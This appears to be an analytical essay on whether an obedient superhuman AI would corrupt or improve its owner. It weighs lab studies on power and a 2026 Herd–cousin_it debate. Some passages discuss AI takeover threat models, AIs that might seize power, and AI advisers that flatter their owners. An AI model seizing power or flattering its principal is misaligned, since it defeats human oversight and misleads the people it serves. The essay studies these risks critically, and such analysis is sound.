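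Like the fan and restaurant experiments, the Zambian comparison has no neutral group, so losing an election may have made the losers less willing to return favours. A politician also has a reason to return favours, because he will need more of them. The owner of an obedient AI would not need them, so the result shows little about him except that a powerful job can change how people treat others.

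Mead, Baumeister and colleagues, in *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism Among Individuals With High Baseline Testosterone* (2018), asked whom power changes most. They told some laboratory volunteers that they would be "Boss" of a group task and would control the others' work and pay. They told the rest that everyone would have equal control. Everyone also heard that they had scored highest on a leadership test. This avoids a problem with the blackjack experiment, in which only the managers were told this.

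Among people with high testosterone for their sex, the bosses felt more entitled and were more willing to misuse power, for example by taking credit for a subordinate's ideas. Being the boss made no difference among people with low testosterone.

The statistics are less clear than that suggests. Testosterone did not significantly change the effect of being the boss on entitlement (p = 0.091), though it did for misuse of power (p = 0.039). Across all 192 people in the analysis, being the boss had no significant effect on either. The group task also never took place, so nobody held power or misused it. At most, the study suggests that power affects some people more than others. This would matter a great deal if one person owned the AI, because the average effect of power would be a poor guide to its effect on that person.

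### Could anything correct the owners?

Hibbard thinks that people can correct bad political decisions, but that they probably could not correct a bad decision in developing AI. Dictators today eventually die, and their generals sometimes desert them before then, but robot soldiers would not desert. Hibbard also expects rich and powerful people to want their own minds to occupy the largest artificial brains and dominate for millions of years, in which case others could not simply wait for them to die.

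One objection to premise 4 is that the AI could correct its owner. No ruler has had such a capable adviser. A decent owner could order it to warn him when he was becoming vain or cruel, and to ignore certain orders if he later gave them. But he would have to do this before he changed, and people who are becoming corrupt may not notice. If he kept the right to cancel the arrangement, he could cancel it as soon as it annoyed him.

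A more ambitious proposal is to give the AI the final goal of following whatever a group of people would conclude if they could think things over in safe and familiar surroundings. The AI would treat its owner's instructions only as evidence of what they would conclude, so it could stop relying on the owner if he became corrupt. Critics reply that people in the middle of a situation may judge it better than imaginary people thinking about it from afar. Remedies like these also work only by making the AI less obedient, so people would have to trust its judgement instead.

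### Why this is not a case for letting AI rule

Davidson compares takeover by AI with takeover by a human, and expects future AIs to have better values than a randomly chosen human. Developers can reward good behaviour and monitor what an AI does, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness. He wrote this in early 2025 and based his view partly on how kind and patient chatbots seemed at the time.

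But a random AI is the wrong comparison, as Davidson says himself. The relevant AI is one that has seized power, and by then something has gone badly wrong with its training. AIs could have better values than humans on average, yet the AIs that seize power could be worse than the humans who do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores for good values follow bell curves, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AIs. If only those below −2 would seize power, the humans who do so will average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6.

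Davidson thinks this kind of picture is too simple. Whether an AI seizes power may depend less on its goals than on whether it respects the law and its instructions. A takeover would then be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but only moderate evidence that it had bad goals. He thinks human usurpers are more likely than an AI to be vengeful or sadistic. He also expects them to make more catastrophic mistakes, though a human who followed AI advice could avoid these.

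He leans towards the view that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but he has serious doubts. Developers may train future AIs mostly on automated tasks that reward completion and efficient use of resources rather than kindness. Such an AI might waste much of the future on things that no human values. He also allows that a human ruler might behave better once their power was secure.

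Even if Davidson is right about which of the two disasters is worse, his essay is not a reason to give AI control, and he considers AI takeover a serious risk. An AI that people deliberately put in charge might have better values than one that seized power, but people would have to be sure of those values beforehand, and they could not easily take the power back.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the problem as a trade-off. An AI with the wrong goals may seize power, because power is useful for almost any goal. Methods that make AI follow human goals reduce this danger, but they also make it more useful to a would-be dictator, who could do little with an AI that didn't follow his goals. If the AI keeps following its owner's goals as they change, he can use it for long, complicated schemes. If it sticks to his original goals, it will be harder for him to misuse but may end up working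 against him.

Developers could avoid the trade-off by aiming the AI at everyone's interests, or by giving it limited goals that it can finish, so that it has less reason to keep seeking power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also list measures that should reduce both dangers, such as slowing the race between developers, having outsiders assess the risks before release, and making companies liable for harm. They think society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden AI takeover, because misuse depends on who has access to the AI, what they want and who is watching them.

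## Whether secure power would make its holder worse or better

Every powerful person studied so far could lose their power. A board can fire a manager, for example, and voters can remove a president. But the owner of an obedient superhuman AI might have *secure* power, meaning that no rival, subject or institution could take it away. Such an owner is the worst case if power itself makes people behave badly, but may be the best case if people behave badly because they fear losing power.

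In 2026 two writers on AI safety, Seth Herd and the pseudonymous cousin_it, debated whether secure power would make its holder worse or better. They exchanged drafts privately for about a month, revising them around ten times to answer each other, and still disagreed when they stopped.

### Herd's case for secure power

Herd thinks most people are basically good, but only in the sense that they wish others well more than they wish them harm. He accepts that powerful people are somewhat worse than average, but worries less than Davidson about this selection effect. He mostly blames rivalry, fear and bad information for the great harm rulers have done.

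A king who lost his throne might be tortured and killed, and so might his family. Herd's main example of competition is the Russian nobles who owned serfs. He thinks few of them were sadists, and that some of the worst abuses happened when a noble faced financial ruin and exploited his serfs more harshly to save his own family. This example is weak evidence, because Herd says everything he knows about the period comes from asking AI models.

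As an example of bad information, Herd describes a Soviet regional party chief who assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Herd thinks that famines caused by bad management killed at least ten times as many people under dictators as malice did, though he adds that this depends on how one counts deaths that rulers foresaw and accepted. That is a big qualification, since a ruler who knows that people are starving and carries on is not just misinformed.

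Someone who owned a superhuman AI and had no rivals would have nobody to fear. As an adviser, the AI would have far more knowledge than any minister and no career to protect. He would not need anyone's labour or land, so he would gain nothing by exploiting people. Generosity would also cost him almost nothing. If he spent one percent of his wealth on everyone else, they could be richer than anyone is today. Herd points out that most people give little to strangers, but few give nothing.

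The last step is that people change over decades, and Herd expects the owner to talk to his adviser, hear his critics and slowly sort out contradictions in what he values. He concludes that "secure power probably purifies", meaning that it makes a person's values more consistent, so it could make a mostly kind person kinder but a truly cruel person worse. He expects most people to end up leaving others free and looking after their welfare, while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects.

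The argument that generosity would require little sacrifice does not depend on the owner improving. An owner with slightly more goodwill than ill will could tell the AI to make people's lives better without becoming any wiser. Herd makes this point in response to critics who doubt that rulers would improve. Improvement matters more if the owner starts out with cruel or very strange ideas about what is good for people.

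Herd puts the chance of good or very good outcomes at 90 to 99 percent if one powerful person gains lasting control of such an AI. He puts the chance of very bad outcomes at 1 to 10 percent for the people most likely to gain it. These are judgements, because there are no past cases to count. The two ranges leave almost no probability for a mediocre future, such as a comfortable world stuck forever with one man's tastes. Herd thinks the owner would eventually get bored of that. He says all this is too uncertain to bet the future on.

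### Leopold's two countries

cousin_it replies that rulers usually treat people worse as the gap in power grows. King Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. This is a useful comparison because it involves the same man, so the difference cannot come from the kind of person who becomes king. But Leopold was also making money from Congolese rubber, and Herd answers that the owner of a superhuman AI would have no such motive.

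cousin_it then turns to people whom the powerful did not need. The early United States had little use for the labour of Native Americans, and this did not protect them. Herd says that the settlers wanted their land. An owner with resources to spare might not want anyone's land, but cousin_it asks why he would spend those resources on the humans who happen to exist. He could create other creatures that he liked better, or keep a few favourite people and discard the rest, and nobody could stop him. Even an owner who meant well could force his ideology on everyone, for example by putting gay people through conversion therapy.

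cousin_it also argues that if people were as good as Herd thinks, there would be much less easily preventable homelessness today. Homelessness still costs money and political effort to prevent, so it is not a perfect test of what people do when kindness is free. But it does suggest that making kindness cheaper may not be enough if the people who could help are not paying attention.

### Would the adviser be honest?

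Herd's case relies on an honest adviser, and cousin_it doubts that a ruler would accept one, since rulers have always liked yes-men. With a flattering AI, the owner could lose touch with reality and come to see other people as less important or less real. As a recent example, cousin_it cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict the government's use of it. That is weak evidence that rulers want flattery, because a government can reject limits on its actions and still want accurate information.

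Herd agrees that today's AI models flatter people a lot, and he blames how companies train them to be useful. He expects this to fade, because an AI with superhuman strategy must be able to tell truth from imagination. But an AI could know that a plan is bad and still praise it. Herd answers that the owner would have to ask for this and would remember asking.

A ruler might end up with a flatterer without ever asking for one. Suppose he tries two versions of his AI adviser. One tells him that his new canal will flood two towns, and that he is ignoring this because he wants a canal named after him. The other mentions the flooding briefly and admires the design. He keeps the second because he prefers its tone. After twenty choices like this, his adviser is a flatterer. Herd concedes that leaders collect flatterers, avoid people who raise painful questions, and may tell an AI to stop raising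 them. He sees this mainly as a short-term danger, but a ruler who shuts out his critics loses the people most likely to change his mind.

One reader of the debate also argued that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve because something in their lives feels wrong and they have run out of distractions, the reader said, but this owner would never run out. The reader compared him to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces a challenge only if he asks for one.

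Herd might reply that over centuries the owner is bound to ask for help in becoming wiser. But the owner could first ask for something else, such as a change to his own mind that removes any interest in wisdom. Suppose that on any given day he makes the wise request with chance *g* and the bad one with chance *b*, both small and constant. The chance that the wise request comes first is then about *g*/(*g* + *b*). If *g* is one in 10,000 and *b* is three in 10,000, that chance is 25 percent, even if he has a million years.

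The same reader pointed out that the AI's framing would steer the owner's reflection, even if the AI never lied. One AI might keep pointing out contradictions in his beliefs and ask whether he wants to resolve them. Another might tell him, perhaps correctly, that he would feel more fulfilled if he studied Confucianism or Scientology. The people who trained the AI would therefore have a lot of influence over his conclusions, and whether Herd's prediction about what most people would conclude is right may depend partly on what kind of AI they would talk to.

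Another reader objected that many people are already physically safe and still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might control culture to protect his reputation. Herd replies that worrying about reputation is far milder than fearing torture, and that the easiest way to be popular is to give people what they want. He also grants that the dictator could have the AI make everyone admire him, which Herd thinks need not be very harmful, though many people would disagree.

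### Leaders who might lose their position

*The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports the experiments closest to Herd's claim. Across five experiments, most leaders did what was good for their group. The exceptions were leaders who both scored high on wanting to dominate others and held an unstable position.

According to a later review by Maner and Case, some participants led a group task, evaluated the other members and decided their rewards. The experimenters told some leaders that their role was fixed, and others that roles might change depending on how everyone performed. Other participants worked in groups of equals. The experimenter then mentioned, as if in passing, that one group member was especially good at the task.

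In one experiment, dominance-minded leaders with unstable positions made a skilled member of a puzzle-building group the timekeeper, who only held a stopwatch. In other experiments, they excluded a skilled person in favour of an inept one, or kept the best clues from the group. In a follow-up, *On keeping your enemies close*, such leaders sat about 5 inches from a talented subordinate, compared with about 25 inches in groups of equals. Dominance-minded leaders did not sabotage the group when their position was secure. Maner and Case suggest that unstable power may corrupt more than absolute power.

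This supports Herd, and it matters that the effect appeared in people who like giving orders, since they are more likely than most to end up owning the AI. But the secure leaders had no reason to sideline a talented subordinate, so the experiments mainly show that people stop defending their position when nobody threatens it. They do not show what secure leaders do when they could profit from hurting others. The secure leaders also behaved much like people in groups of equals, so the result fits the idea that secure power does not corrupt, but it is not evidence that secure power makes people better.

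Rivalry also had a more complicated effect than Herd's account suggests. When their group was competing against another, even the insecure leaders stopped undermining it, presumably because they needed their best people to win. The owner of a superhuman AI would not need such people.

### People with no power at all

cousin_it's claim that a bigger gap in power leads to worse treatment has a surprising exception. In an *ultimatum game*, one person proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept the offer or refuse it, in which case neither gets anything. Handgraaf and colleagues used a modified version, reported in *Less power or powerless?* (2008), to vary how much power the recipient had. Offers fell as the recipient's power shrank, but rose again when the recipient had none. People facing a completely powerless recipient seemed to stop treating the game as a negotiation and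 to feel responsible for the other person. The recipients did not see this coming, and preferred having a little power to having none.

This is good evidence for Herd, because everyone else would be powerless against the owner. But a laboratory game is very different from ruling the world. The person making the offer had only one stranger to think about, and being fair cost little money. It is much easier to feel responsible for one person for a few minutes than for billions of people for decades. The Congolese had very little power against Leopold, and that did not make him feel responsible for them.

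A different modified ultimatum game supports cousin_it's view. The experimenters varied how easily the people receiving offers could act together to resist. When this was hard or impossible, the people making the offers divided the resources less equally from the start. So other people's powerlessness does not reliably make the powerful feel responsible for them.

### Leaders who could take what they liked

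Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave people real control over money. In their first study, they randomly chose 162 of 478 Swiss business students as leaders, each with one or three followers. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points to give the follower 20 more, or gain 50 points by taking 60 from the follower. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and took 180 in total from their followers.

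Leaders with one follower and three options had a 39 percent chance of making a choice that enriched them at the group's expense. The chance rose to 61 percent with three followers instead of one, 59 percent with a fourth option, and 78 percent with both.

Some of this may have causes other than corruption by power. The researchers kept the total loss the same, so when a leader with three followers took 50 points, each follower lost 20 instead of 60. Leaders may have felt this did less harm to any one person. The fourth option also tripled the most a leader could gain, so it gave leaders a bigger temptation as well as more choice.

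The second study followed 168 leaders through three stages of five rounds each. Beforehand, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do, and about 3 percent chose the greedy option. They then gave 72 of the leaders two extra followers in the second stage and the very greedy option in the third. Among leaders who had rejected the greedy option beforehand, 19 percent of those given more power never chose it in those two stages, compared with 47 percent of the others. Leaders who scored higher on a test of honesty were less greedy at the start, but more power affected them just as much.

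This favours cousin_it's view. The leaders had no rivals, and their followers could not refuse, punish or replace them, so their power was secure within the game. They still broke a rule they had just endorsed, so fear is evidently not needed to make people selfish. However, the game did not test generosity that costs the giver little, since leaders had to give up real money to be fair. Herd can say that a man who owns everything would not bother to take 50 points from anyone. The game also lasted only minutes, so it is weak evidence about the effects of holding power for decades, although the leaders whose power stayed the same did not become greedier over the three stages.

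A later study, *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), found suggestive evidence that power over others makes people more selfish by weakening their principled moral reasoning. If secure power has the same effect, that is a problem for Herd, because he relies on the owner's reasoning to make the owner better.

### Ruling others and running one's own life

*Power Corrupts, but Control Does Not* (Cislak, Cichocka and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes influence over other people from control over the course of one's own life, though a high position usually brings both. A retired teacher with good savings may have plenty of control over her own life and hardly any influence over others.

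The first of three surveys covered 793 Polish adults. People who felt they had more power over others reported more verbal aggression, while those with more control over their own lives reported less, once the analysis accounted for the overlap between the two. On a seven-point scale of aggression, each extra point of power went with 0.21 points more aggression (interval 0.14 to 0.29), and each extra point of personal control with 0.17 points less (0.08 to 0.26). The second survey asked 445 American workers about their willingness to exploit others and found a similar pattern, though the result for personal control was not quite statistically significant. In the third, of 557 Polish employees, senior managers had more power over others and more personal control than junior staff, and overall were at most slightly more aggressive and exploitative.

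People described themselves in these surveys, so the results cannot show what caused what. Aggressive people may seek power over others, or may think they have more of it than they do. In the first survey, personal control was unrelated to aggression until the researchers adjusted for power over others.

The result partly supports both sides. Herd's argument is about safety and freedom from threats, which is close to personal control, while cousin_it's is about power over others. The owner of a superhuman AI would have far more of both than anyone in the surveys. But if personal control improves people, a society could make many people safe and independent without giving any of them power over the rest.

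### Would it be worse to give everyone such an AI?

Herd defends concentrated power mainly as the lesser evil. If millions of people had obedient AI capable of inventing new weapons and building still better AI, he fears that whoever struck first could win, which would give the most vicious person an advantage. To prevent this, somebody would have to watch every laboratory and computer closely, and that person would hold the concentrated power that spreading AI was supposed to avoid. He therefore thinks the fewer people who control such AI at first, the better, though he would prefer a small cooperative group to one person, because averaging the members' wishes would dilute the influence of anyone horrible. He would like the public to direct that group.

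cousin_it denies that spreading AI would be worse. Defences improve along with weapons, so threatening the whole world keeps getting harder. If somebody made a virus in a basement, somebody else's AI could find a cure, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. He also argues that sharing power has usually worked well, and says that India's terrible famines under British rule stopped after independence. But independence made India's government answer to Indians. It did not give each of them an army, so the example is a better argument for public control of AI than for private ownership of it.

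His argument about defence also needs to hold for nearly every weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten new kinds of weapon appear and each independently has a 95 percent chance of being adequately countered in time. The chance that all ten are countered is only about 60 percent. cousin_it grants that there could be an exception, but thinks the danger from overlords is much more certain. Some of his defences also depend on a government with stronger AI than everyone else. Herd replies that such a government could turn its AI on its own citizens, and that the citizens' weaker AIs would not stop it.

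One reader suggested a compromise in which everybody could use a powerful AI but nobody could seize it. It would refuse to help with weapons such as nuclear bombs, and the public would have a say in its other limits. AI companies already offer broad access with restrictions, but they write those themselves. The difficult part is stopping the company, a hacker or a head of state from taking control, and the reader half-seriously suggested putting the servers on the Moon to prevent this.

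Herd's warning applies only to AI that could take over the world or create weapons capable of destroying it. He thinks sharing weaker models widely may well help. Both he and cousin_it would prefer value-aligned AI, or not building such powerful AI at all. Herd argues about which option is the lesser evil because he expects the first superhuman AIs to follow instructions, and doubts that developers will wait until they know how to build something better.
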